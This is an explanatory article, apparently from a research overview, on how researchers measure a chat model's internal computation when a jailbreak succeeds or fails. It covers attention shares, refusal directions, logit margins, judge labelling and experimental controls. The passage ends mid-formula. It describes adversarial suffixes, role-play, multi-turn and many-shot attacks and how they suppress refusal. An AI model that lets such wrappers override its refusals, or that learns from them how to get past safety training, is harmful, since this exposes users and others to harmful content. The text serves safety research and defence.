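# Measuring a language model's internal response to a jailbreak: attention, hidden states, refusal directions and logits

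## What a chat model computes before it refuses or complies

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Most studies of jailbreaks send the prompt, read the reply and count how often the model complied. Researchers who can run a model on their own hardware can also record the numbers it computes while producing the reply. They mostly record four things: where the model's attention goes at each layer, how its internal vectors change, how far those vectors lie along a direction associated with refusal, and whether refusing or complying words score higher at the start of the reply. All four come from the same computation, and each is hard to interpret without knowing where in that computation it is measured.

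### From the prompt to the first word

The chat models in these studies are decoder-only transformers, neural networks that take a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and compute the probability of each possible next token. A tokenizer converts the prompt into tokens from a finite vocabulary, and each token has a fixed vector called its embedding (*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, 2026).

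Suppose the tokenizer splits the request "Tell me how to pick my neighbour's lock" into nine tokens. The chat software places them inside a chat template, a fixed frame of marker tokens that separates the user's words from the model's. The template of Qwen Chat, a family of open-weight models, has three tokens before the request (a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break) and five after it (a marker that closes the turn, a line break, another opening marker, the word "assistant", a line break). The prompt *x* is the whole sequence, so here it has *n* = 17 positions, with the request at positions 4 to 12. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, call the template tokens after the request (here, positions 13 to 17) the post-instruction tokens. In this account, a system prompt at the start would only shift the numbering.

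Each position then carries a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, up through the layers. This is the hidden state. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state at position *i* after layer *l*, with $h_i^{(0)}$ for the embedding and *L* for the last layer. Leaving out some rescaling steps, every layer makes two additions:

$$\tilde h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\big)$$

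$$h_i^{(l)} = \tilde h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention block moves information between positions using many attention heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what each head computes. For position *i*, the head computes a positive weight $a_{i,j}$ for every position *j* up to and including *i*, and these weights sum to one. The head multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result to the hidden state at *i*. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) processes each position separately.

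The attention and MLP blocks add to the vector and never overwrite it, so researchers also call the running total the residual stream. A hidden state is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention head and MLP so far, which lets a researcher measure how much a single head contributed.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns $h_n^{(L)}$, the final vector at the last position, into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Suppose "I", usually the first token of "I cannot", has a logit of 14 and "Sure" has 12. Then "I" is *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. Adding 10 to every logit would not change this ratio, so only differences between logits are meaningful, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural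 Obfuscation* (2025) points out.

The software picks a token, either the top-scoring one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it as position 18. The model then runs again on the longer sequence, and the two steps repeat until the reply ends.

### Where the four readings sit

| Reading | Taken from | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention share | A head's weights $a_{n,j}$ in layer *l* | What fraction of this head's attention, from the last position, falls on the harmful request? |
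| Hidden-state movement | $h_i^{(l)}$ with and without the jailbreak | At which layers does the added text shift the internal state, and towards which other prompts? |
| Projection on the refusal direction | The component of $h_i^{(l)}$ along one fixed direction | Does the state still resemble that of a prompt the model refuses? |
| Logit margin | The logits at position *n*, then at each reply token | Do complying or refusing words lead? |

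Within a single forward pass, each layer can affect only the layers after it and the logits. Attention in layer 10, for example, can change the hidden states from layer 10 onward, and through them the logits. The logits can't affect earlier layers in that pass, but they can affect later computation once the first reply token is chosen from them and added to the sequence, because every later position can attend to that token.

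The two readings in the middle rows compare vectors. The basic operation is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For (3, 4) and (2, 1) it is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10. A dot product grows when the vectors point the same way and also when either one gets longer. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both lengths, here 5 and about 2.24, which gives 0.89. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite). Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) doubles the dot product to 20 but leaves the cosine at 0.89. Hidden states usually grow longer from layer to layer because each block adds to them, so two studies of the same model can place the strongest effect at different layers if one reports dot products and the other reports cosines.

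To measure how well a reading predicts the outcome, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three jailbreak attempts succeed with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two fail with scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The successful attempt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that doesn't help predict the outcome would have an AUC of 0.5.

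*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports an average logit margin of 0.771 over the first five reply tokens of 720 jailbreak attempts. The attempts cover twelve combinations of model and attack, whose averages range from 0.520 to 0.964. The highest average is based on only five successful attempts.

### Why the last positions matter

Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden states at position 12, where the example request ends, do not depend on any later text. Text appended after the request can therefore act only through later positions, whereas a role-play frame placed before the request can change all of the request's hidden states. The prompt ends at position 17, and the first word of the reply comes from the logits at that position.

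*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) argues that in a chat model that starts answering immediately, the choice between refusing and complying has to happen at the boundary between the user's message and the answer. A search by Arditi and colleagues fits this argument. In 13 chat models, they tested vectors from every token position after the user's instruction, and from most layers, to find the one that best controlled refusal. The best vector came from the last position in nine models and from the fifth from last in three. In Llama-3's template, the fifth-from-last position is the marker that closes the user's message.

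The boundary determines how the reply opens, but the reply may not continue that way. In one example from the same paper, a Qwen model that the researchers had altered to weaken refusal first declines and then supplies an outline.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) report further evidence in *Any-Depth Alignment* that template tokens collect safety-relevant information. They inserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn into replies already under way, and trained linear classifiers on the hidden states there. The classifiers distinguished harmful conversations from benign ones with over 99.5% accuracy on validation data, consistently better than classifiers trained on the last generated token. Directly after the prompt, however, before any reply, the harmful and benign states overlapped in a plot for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so it may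 hide a separation that exists in the full space. The data also drew on WildJailbreak, which includes adversarial prompts, so some of the overlap may come from jailbreaks that made the hidden states for harmful prompts resemble those for benign ones.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, so what they compute before refusing or complying includes that text. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four open models on 1,946 prompts, sampling five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. Fixing the chain removed much of the variation in compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the standard deviation of a compliance score between 0 and 1 fell to 0.003.

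Small differences in the wording of a model's reasoning could determine the result. For one prompt about identity theft, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.98 over 15 runs when its reasoning opened with "I'm trying to figure out how", and 0.00 when it opened with "someone is asking me how". A measurement taken at the end of the prompt cannot detect this difference, because the reasoning comes later.

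### What safety training adds

Pretraining on web text produces a model that does little more than predict the next token. Developers then fine-tune it on example replies. Usually they also train it on preferences between replies, using either reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from those preferences without a separate reward model. This training is partly meant to make the model decline harmful requests.

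In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured where in a reply safety training changes a model's predictions. They ran aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on the same harmful answers and compared their next-token distributions at each step. The distributions differed greatly over the first few tokens and little after that. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful output in 68.6% of cases, but in only 2.1% when the researchers forced its reply to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". When they forced the aligned models to begin with part of a harmful answer, harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

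This is convenient for measurement because much of the effect of training appears where the last prompt position feeds into the reply. The finding is about models from 2024, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe tokens far into the reply. Between positions 20 and 100, mean suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard DPO.

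The choice between refusing and complying is also becoming less binary. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 towards safe partial answers and redirections, where earlier training had favoured flat refusal. Such a reply may open with neither "I cannot" nor "Sure", so it is unclear how a score that compares refusing words with complying words should classify it.

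### The main families of jailbreak

A jailbreak's wrapper is the text it adds around a harmful request. The wrapper's position and length matter most for measurement.

An adversarial suffix is a machine-optimised, usually unreadable string appended to a request. The best-known method for producing one is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). Interpretability researchers often use suffixes, probably in part because the request itself stays intact and is easy to compare with and without the suffix. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) notes that the latest models resist suffixes better, so some of that research describes a fading weakness.

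Role-play templates give the model a persona or a fictional setting in which the rules supposedly do not apply. *Snare* (2026) gives the "Do Anything Now" series as an example of these human-written prompts. The request is surrounded by a lot of other text and may be reworded.

Multi-turn attacks start with innocuous messages and escalate over several exchanges. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports a success rate above 70% for one of them, Crescendo. Calculating the share of attention on "the harmful request" requires labeling a single span of text as that request, but a multi-turn attack may have no such span because each turn looks harmless alone.

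Many-shot jailbreaks fill a long context with demonstrations of compliance before the real request, and *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) notes that success rises with the number of demonstrations. Attention on the request can fall in these prompts just because the context contains so many other tokens.

The same family of attack can succeed much more often on one model than on another. With 60 prompts per condition, Park and colleagues found that GCG succeeded 8.3% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 76.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B.

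### What a success label leaves out

The standard measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge, often another model, labels the jailbroken model's reply as compliant. Each reply gets a single yes or no. Park and colleagues object that the same "yes" can arise in different ways: the model's refusal may never have been triggered, may have appeared and then been suppressed, or may have come too late to matter.

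They illustrate how late refusal can emerge by putting one harmful question to Mistral-7B using two attacks. Refusing words overtook complying words at the fifth reply token in a multi-turn attack that failed, but only at the forty-second in a fictional template that succeeded. Across all their attempts, the margin between refusing and complying words stayed on the complying side in 92.3% of successful jailbreaks, but also in 49.7% of failed ones. Their fixed list of words therefore misses many refusals, so the 92.3% figure doesn't establish that refusal never triggered in those jailbreaks.

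Logits also cannot show whether a refusal never began or built up in the hidden states and disappeared before the output, because the final scores may be identical in both cases. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for the second case in reasoning models in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on hidden states, to predict refusal and applied it to each token. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose during the reasoning, held steady at about the same level as in well-aligned models, and dropped sharply at the template tokens that close the reasoning.

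That plateau may not be refusal. The probe was trained to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary chat, so it may be detecting a harmful topic. The intervention is better evidence, because switching off a small set of attention heads that lowered the score reduced attack success in the poorly aligned models to below 10%.

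## Choosing prompts, controls and outcome labels

Like the probe that Yin and colleagues trained, any of the four readings may reflect something other than refusal. A jailbreak makes a prompt longer, changes its style and sometimes rewords the request, and any of these changes could affect a reading. Researchers need comparison prompts to separate these effects, and a reliable record of what the model did.

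### Five versions of one prompt

This example uses the earlier request, "Tell me how to pick my neighbour's lock", and a reading that is usually high when the model refuses. The table gives made-up values for five prompts.

| Prompt | Reading | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 10 | Baseline that the model refuses |
| Harmful request in the jailbreak wrapper | 3 | The case under study, with the topic unchanged |
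| Harmful request in a neutral wrapper of equal length | 8 | Shows the effect of length |
| Harmless request alone | 1 | Baseline that the model answers |
| Harmless request in the jailbreak wrapper | 2 | Shows the effect of the wrapper's format |

The jailbreak lowers the reading by 7, from 10 to 3. The neutral wrapper lowers it by 2, so extra length could explain about 2 points of that drop. The harmless prompts help to explain the rest. The harmful and harmless requests are 9 apart without a wrapper and only 1 apart inside the jailbreak wrapper, so the wrapper has removed most of the difference between them. If the wrapped harmless request had scored −6, the gap would still be 9, because the wrapper would have lowered both readings by 7. The drop from 10 to 3 would then be weak evidence of how the model handles the harmful request.

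The harmless request should stay close to the harmful one in topic and phrasing. For example, "Tell me how to oil my neighbour's lock" differs by one word from "Tell me how to pick my neighbour's lock". The match is often looser in practice. Arditi and colleagues took their harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so subject matter could account for part of any difference between their harmful and harmless sets.

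The model must also refuse the plain harmful request, because otherwise the jailbreak has no refusal to overcome. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, used 100 harmful requests that each drew an explicit refusal on its own, then put each one into nine kinds of jailbreak.

### Controls in real experiments

To study an adversarial suffix, Arditi and colleagues chose 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B Chat refused. They ran each one unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They also ran 128 harmless instructions that the model answered. The adversarial suffix suppressed the refusal direction and the random suffixes did not, so length alone can't explain the effect. They drew a new random suffix for every instruction, so the comparison doesn't depend on the quirks of any single random string.

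The experiment used one model and one adversarial suffix. It didn't include harmless instructions with the suffix attached, so it can't show whether the suffix affects them in the same way.

Random text is a fairly weak match for a jailbreak's style. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) compared six kinds of suffix on the same 30 harmful instructions: GCG suffixes, a handwritten jailbreak, random characters or words, irrelevant prose, formatting instructions, and a forceful demand that the reply begin with a greeting. The greeting demand is an especially useful control because it pressures the model to open its reply a certain way without pressuring it to comply with the harmful instruction.

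The suffix experiment had no harmless prompts in jailbreak wrappers, but Park and colleagues included them. For each combination of model and attack, they matched the 60 harmful prompts with 60 that had the same wrapper but a benign request. They used the benign prompts to calibrate their logit margins, which was necessary because the raw margins differed between attacks even when the request was benign. The average margin over the reply favoured refusing words in three of the four models on benign prompts with GCG suffixes, but favoured complying words in all four on benign prompts in the multi-turn format.

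They also tested a rule that stops a reply if refusing words have not overtaken complying words within five tokens. The rule never stopped a reply to a plain benign prompt, but it stopped 46.0% of replies to benign prompts in jailbreak wrappers. Testing only plain prompts would have missed these false alarms. Adding a condition based on the margin before the first reply token cut that rate to 12.6%, but the rule then prevented fewer jailbreaks.

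### Prompt labels and outcome labels

A prompt label records what kind of prompt the researcher sent, such as "jailbreak" or "ordinary request", while an outcome label records how the model responded. A classifier trained on hidden states with prompt labels can score very well by detecting an odd string or a fictional framing. A high score then shows that the hidden states encode these features, which is expected because they are in the input. It doesn't show whether the jailbreak worked or why.

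Comparing successful and failed attempts with the same attack avoids this problem, since both groups contain the wrapper. Ben-Tov and colleagues combined 1,200 GCG suffixes with 741 harmful instructions, giving nearly 900,000 prompts with many successes and many failures. For one experiment, they selected 300 pairs in which the same instruction succeeded with one suffix and failed with another, which kept the topic constant within each pair.

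Pooling different models and attacks can bring the confound back. In the study by Park and colleagues, the point at which refusing words first overtook complying words predicted success with an AUC of 0.784 over all attempts. The average AUC for a single combination of model and attack was 0.679, and for GCG on Qwen the AUC was 0.519, close to chance. Success rates ranged from 5% to 80% across the combinations, so some of the pooled AUC probably came from differences between combinations rather than between attempts within the same combination.

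Outcome labels can also be confounded with topic if the "failures" include harmless prompts. Park and colleagues compared the words in successful jailbreak replies with those in a set containing both failed attempts and benign replies. Their word lists reached an AUC of 0.996. However, the words that supposedly indicated refusal included "energy", "sleep" and "cooking", which presumably came from the benign replies. Much of the score may therefore reflect a difference in topic.

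### How outcome labels go wrong

The easiest way to label a reply is to search it for refusal phrases. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, counted a reply as a successful jailbreak if it had at least ten characters and contained none of 30 such phrases. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, give an example where this kind of rule fails. Asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, a model warned parents that detergent could be deadly. The model had in effect refused, but without a standard refusal phrase, so a check of the reply's opening words counted it as a jailbreak.

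A model sometimes opens its reply with "Sure" and then refuses. Ben-Tov and colleagues put these replies in a separate category of failed attacks, with the example "Sure, I'll help you. I cannot." A check of the opening words would label this reply a success. Searching the whole reply for phrases such as "I cannot" correctly labels it a refusal, but would also mislabel a reply in which the model declines and then supplies the harmful content. The first error is a particular problem for studies of logits, because the margin at the first reply token also favours compliance when the reply opens with "Sure". The margin and the label can therefore agree even though the model refused.

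*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared automated judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies. A keyword judge agreed with the experts on 62.0% of replies and GPT-4 on 92.0%. The published error rates imply that the experts counted 38 successful jailbreaks, the keyword judge 66 and GPT-4 36. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar result from the developers of the benchmark JailbreakBench, who tested judges on 200 prompts and replies and found that phrase matching reached only 56.0% agreement.

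Phrase matching may still be good enough to rank models. Across 79 models, Helm and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the success rates from a keyword judge and those from a language-model judge. But internal measurements need the right label for each attempt, because each reading comes from a particular attempt.

Safety classifiers judge whether text is harmful, not whether it answers the request. A reply can be toxic without answering, and a dangerous answer can use neutral language (Mu, 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*). *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also found that role-play text and code snippets in the wrapper often misled OpenAI's moderation classifier. Arditi and colleagues gave each reply two labels, using a phrase search for refusal and Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier for harmful content. With both labels, a researcher can separate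 harmful answers from replies that neither refuse nor contain anything harmful.

StrongREJECT scores each reply from 0 to 1. A judge model gives refusals a zero and rates other replies on how specific and convincing they are. Mu found that StrongREJECT was 89.5% accurate on a dataset of 400 replies with human labels. JADES, which breaks the request into smaller questions and scores each, reached 92.3%, but the dataset came from the same work that introduced JADES. StrongREJECT's accuracy also depends on the quality of its judge model. When Davis and colleagues used judges with 8 to 12 billion parameters, its scores for refusals were off by about 0.30 on average.

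Counting successes from a graded score also requires a cutoff. Davis and colleagues used 0.5. Ben-Tov and colleagues, using StrongREJECT's trained classifier, counted scores of at least 0.65 as successes and scores up to 0.35 as failures, and labelled the rest borderline. A score of 0.55 is a success in the first study and borderline in the second. Dropping borderline replies gives cleaner groups to compare, but it makes a reading seem to separate outcomes better than it would across all replies.

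General-purpose language models used as judges also make mistakes. In another example from Davis and colleagues, a user asks how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices without detection. The reply begins with "Certainly" but explains how to investigate a compromised wallet. A judge model labeled it a successful jailbreak. For one GCG variant, changing only the judge model raised the reported success rate from 6% to 88%.

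Grading errors cause the most trouble for internal measurements when they depend on the wrapper. Bin Safi gave the same 900 replies and grading instructions to eight models, and their labels gave compliance rates from 1.0% to 24.8%. The smaller graders often labelled compliant replies "evasive", especially when the harmful content was inside a story. Of the 26 replies to fictional prompts that the reference grader labelled compliant, Llama-3.1-8B labelled none compliant and gpt-oss-20b labelled all of them compliant. Researchers who used Llama-3.1-8B as the grader would record many successful fictional jailbreaks as failures, and could then mistake this labelling error for a difference in how the attacks work internally.

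Overall agreement can hide the problem. On another set of 900 replies, Llama-3.1-8B found no compliant replies but still agreed with the reference grader 78.0% of the time, because most of the replies were refusals.

Human audits help to find such errors, but people also disagree. In Park and colleagues' study, two raters from the research team labelled 240 replies as safe, ambiguous or harmful, and agreed on 80.4% of them. After they settled their disagreements, 108 replies were labelled ambiguous. Among the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label on 103, Llama Guard on 102 and the HarmBench classifier on 88. The team deliberately included many replies on which the automatic judges disagreed, so these judges would probably do better on ordinary replies.

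More outcome categories can make an audit more informative. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) separates refusal, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance and incoherent text. In its audit, the WildGuard classifier labelled many refusals as compliance but rarely made the opposite error.

### Token position and decoding

Position numbers can't be compared directly when prompts differ in length. Adding a 20-token suffix to the lock request moves the post-instruction tokens from positions 13–17 to positions 33–37. Researchers therefore count back from the end of the prompt. The final template token is the same in every version, so any difference in measurements there has to come from the text before it.

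Ben-Tov and colleagues found causal evidence that the template tokens matter for GCG. When they stopped these tokens from attending to the suffix in 1,000 successful jailbreaks of Gemma2-2B, the jailbreaks consistently failed. Blocking other parts of the sequence from attending to the suffix had this effect only occasionally. The experiment tested suffixes, so the same positions may or may not be the best choice for role-play or multi-turn attacks.

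Measurements taken during the reply are harder to compare. The hidden state at "Sure" differs from the one at "I" partly because the tokens are different. Researchers can remove this difference by giving both runs the same opening words, but they may then be studying a reply the model would not have written.

A reading at the last prompt position is fixed for a given prompt, but the outcome can vary under random sampling. Many studies use greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token. This makes the outcome repeatable, but it can't show how often a prompt would succeed under sampling. Bin Safi found that moving from greedy decoding to sampling at a temperature of 0.7 changed the refusal rate on plain harmful requests by 2 points for one model and 5 for another. When researchers draw several replies per prompt, they should average the outcomes for each prompt, as Park and colleagues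 did, because replies to the same prompt are not independent tests.

The limit on response length can also affect the outcome label. Arditi and colleagues generated up to 512 tokens. A much shorter limit could cut off a late refusal, so that the judge sees only the compliant opening.

### Held-out requests and attacks

Researchers often search many layers and token positions for the best reading. A model with 24 layers and five post-instruction tokens has 120 combinations to try, and some will look good by luck. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to calculate their candidate directions, then 32 more of each to choose one. They removed any instructions that overlapped with the data for their main refusal tests.

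When each request appears in several wrappers, the train/test split has to keep all versions of a request on the same side. Bin Safi's 100 requests and nine attacks make 900 prompts. Splitting those prompts at random would put most requests in both the training and test data, and a classifier could then do well by memorizing topics.

Testing a reading on new requests shows whether it works beyond the topics used to build it. Testing whether it works on a new kind of jailbreak requires leaving out an entire attack family when building it. When Park and colleagues tested their word lists this way, the lists had AUCs of 0.89 to 0.93 on the attack used to build them and 0.53 to 0.73 on other attacks. These lists used the text of finished replies, but a classifier trained on hidden states from a single attack could fail for the same reason.

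### How many successes are enough?

The number of prompts can be a misleading measure of how much data a study has. If five of 60 prompts succeed, the success rate is 8.3%, but its 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 4% to 18%. There is even less data for comparing internal readings between successful and failed attempts, because only five attempts succeeded.

Park and colleagues had two combinations of attack and model with only three successes each. In one of them, the multi-turn attack on Llama, the calibrated shift in logit margin was 1.03, with a bootstrap interval of 0.95 to 1.09. A different attack on the same model had 33 successes and a wider interval of 0.55 to 1.21. The narrower interval is not better evidence, because a bootstrap resamples the observed attempts, and resamples of three similar attempts vary little. Park and colleagues treated intervals from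 so few successes as descriptive only.

They also used a permutation test, which shuffles the success and failure labels thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a shift as large as the real one. After correcting for running twelve tests, they found a reliable shift in seven combinations.

### What a study should report

Bin Safi proposes publishing eight items with any jailbreak success rate, including the full grading instructions. In that study, later decisions about how to apply the categories raised one grader's non-refusal rate from 42.3% to 58.7% on the same replies but barely changed its compliance rate. The list below combines these eight items with the details needed for internal readings.

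- The source of the harmful requests, any filtering, and whether the model refuses each request without a wrapper.
- The control prompts, including how closely they match the jailbreak in topic, length and format.
- The layer and token position of each reading, and the data used to choose them.
- The decoding temperature, the reply length limit and the number of replies per prompt.
- The exact judge model, its settings, and how often it changes its verdict on the same reply.
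- The full grading instructions, any score cutoff, and the treatment of partial, off-topic and garbled replies.
- The number of replies in every category, with separate rates for compliance and non-refusal.
- The size, selection and agreement rate of any human audit, or a statement that there was none.
- Any requests or attack families that appear in both the training and test data.
- The number of successes and failures for each model and attack, with confidence intervals that treat repeated versions of a request as related.

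## Measuring attention to the harmful request, layer by layer

If a jailbreak works by making the model overlook the harmful request, the change should appear in how much attention the request receives.

The usual measure is the attention share. For head *k* in layer *l*, add up the weights from the last prompt position *n* to every position in *R*, the set of positions that hold the request:

$$s_R^{(l,k)} = \sum_{j \in R} a_{n,j}^{(l,k)}$$

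In the lock example, *n* is 17 and *R* is positions 4 to 12. If a head gives each of the nine request tokens a weight of 0.05, the share is 0.45 and the template tokens receive the other 0.55. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 such shares for every prompt.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, turn the share into a comparison between two prompts. Their attention rate divides the share with the wrapper by the share without it:

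$$r^{(l,k)} = \frac{s_R^{(l,k)} \text{ with the wrapper}}{s_R^{(l,k)} \text{ without the wrapper}}$$

A wrapper that lowers a head's share from 0.45 to 0.18 gives a rate of 0.4. A rate of 1 means no change.

Both measures require the researcher to mark the tokens of the original request, so the request must appear intact in the prompt. Marking them is easy with an adversarial suffix, which is added after the request, but impossible when an attack rewrites the request from scratch.

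### Attention during a suffix attack

Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection and used GCG with a 60-token suffix to attack four open models (Gemma2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). They measured the attention rate of every head in every layer before optimising the suffix and again after 2,000 steps. The median rate fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 on Gemma2-9B and also fell on the other three models. They named this pattern "attention slipping".

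A median of 0.3 means that at least half of the heads cut the request's share by 70% or more. Most of those heads are presumably unrelated to refusal, so much of the fall is probably a general response to the suffix.

Attention to the request also seems to fall more often than the attack succeeds. In a later experiment with nearly the same settings, Hu and colleagues found that GCG succeeded 42% of the time on average across the four undefended models, and only 11% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, although attention to the request fell on Llama too. They did not plot successful and failed attempts separately, so the figures can't show whether attention fell further when the attack worked.

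### How much of the fall comes from length?

A head's attention weights sum to one, so tokens added to a prompt can take attention away from the request. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a 12-token request in a 20-token prompt gets a share of 12/20, or 0.60. Adding a 60-token suffix lengthens the prompt to 80 tokens and lowers the share to 12/80, or 0.15, so the attention rate is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. The rate would be the same if the request and suffix were harmless text of the same lengths.

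Under even attention, the rate depends only on the length of the prompt without the wrapper (*n*) and the number of tokens the wrapper adds (*c*):

$$r = \frac{n}{n + c}$$

For a many-shot jailbreak that puts 2,000 tokens of demonstrations before the same 20-token prompt, the rate would be about 0.01.

The suffix on Gemma2-9B had 60 tokens at both the start and end of optimisation, so length can't explain the fall in the rate from 0.8 to 0.3. Without the starting rate, the final rate would be weak evidence, since any 60 tokens might produce something similar. The starting rate also shows that the heads were not spreading their attention evenly, because 60 unoptimised tokens lowered the median rate by only a fifth.

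The two suffixes still differed in ways other than their effect on refusal. GCG's default starting point is a row of exclamation marks, according to Ben-Tov and colleagues. A varied string may attract more attention than a row of identical marks whether or not it weakens refusal, so sixty random words would have been a better comparison.

To study attacks that have no clear series of steps from failure to success, Hu and colleagues also took finished jailbreak prompts and replaced a random part of the wrapper with the placeholder "x". They masked 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% or none of it. Besides GCG, they tested AutoDAN, an automated method that surrounds the request with readable text, and many-shot prompts with eight demonstrations. As they masked less of the wrapper, the attack success rate rose and the attention rate fell.

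Because the placeholders fill the gaps, the masked and unmasked prompts should have similar lengths. The test therefore extends the finding to readable wrappers and to text that comes before the request. It is weaker as evidence about cause, because masking destroys the wrapper's meaning along with whatever attracts attention to it. Masking could therefore change both attention and the jailbreak's success without one affecting the other.

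### Why attention weights can mislead

Researchers disagree about whether a large attention weight means that a token matters to the output, as many early studies of transformers assumed. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues argue in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) that a token's contribution depends on both the weight and the length of the transformed vector it multiplies. A token with a large weight and a very short vector therefore adds almost nothing.

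They checked how much this matters in BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Punctuation and the special tokens that mark the start of a passage and the breaks between paragraphs received very large weights, but their contributions were generally small. For the separator token, the weight and the vector's length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads tended to give it more weight where its vector was shorter. For ordinary tokens the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). The lengths also varied a lot within some heads. In the most extreme one, the longest transformed vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

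Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that BERT's separator tokens attract a great deal of attention, yet changing those attention weights had no real effect on the words the model predicted. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when the text has nothing for it to collect. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found fit this explanation.

The marker tokens in a chat template may absorb attention in a similar way. If one marker takes 90% of a head's attention but adds almost nothing to the hidden state, the request's share of attention can't exceed 10%, even if the request supplies nearly all of what the head adds.

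The attention rate is a ratio, so it also doesn't show how large the shares were. A head whose share falls from 0.002 to 0.001 has a rate of 0.5, and so does a head whose share falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The two count equally in a median over all heads, even though the first gave the request almost no attention in either case.

Averaging over heads can also hide changes in the important ones. Suppose eight of a model's 1,024 heads detect harmful requests, and a jailbreak lowers their shares from 0.9 to 0.1 while the other heads stay the same. The mean share falls by only 0.006. Safety-relevant heads may well be few in real models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) selected the eight Llama-2 heads with the most influence on safety for each prompt, and found that their combined influence was much lower with jailbreak prompts than with plain harmful requests.

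Changes in individual heads can also cancel out in an average. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) measured how much each head contributes to the refusal direction. In the first 13 layers of Llama-3-8B, successful jailbreaks weakened the contributions of 21 heads and strengthened those of 17 others. An average over all 38 heads would show much less change than took place.

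Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, average in this way. For each layer, they computed one attention map for benign prompts and one for jailbreak prompts, each averaged over all heads and all prompts of that kind. The maps differed in small, localised ways, which they interpret as the jailbreak redirecting attention to particular instruction tokens. But the benign prompts were not matched to the jailbreaks, so the differences could come from length, format or topic. Kadali and Papalexakis also note that attention alone does not encode semantic content.

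A share measured at the last position also misses information that arrives indirectly. In the lock example, a head in layer 5 could copy information about the request into position 13, the marker that closes the user's turn. A head in layer 10 could then read it from there. The layer 10 head would have an attention share of zero on the request, even though all the information it read came from the request.

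### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues address the problem of vector size with a dominance score, which measures how much each part of the prompt adds to the output of an attention block. Leaving out some rescaling steps, position *j* adds this vector to the last position in layer *l*:

$$c_j^{(l)} = \sum_k a_{n,j}^{(l,k)} \, W^{(l,k)} h_j^{(l-1)}$$

Here $W^{(l,k)}$ is the matrix that head *k* applies to each hidden state before adding the results together. The sum of these vectors over all positions is the block's total output, $y^{(l)}$. The dominance of a part *P* of the prompt, such as the suffix, is

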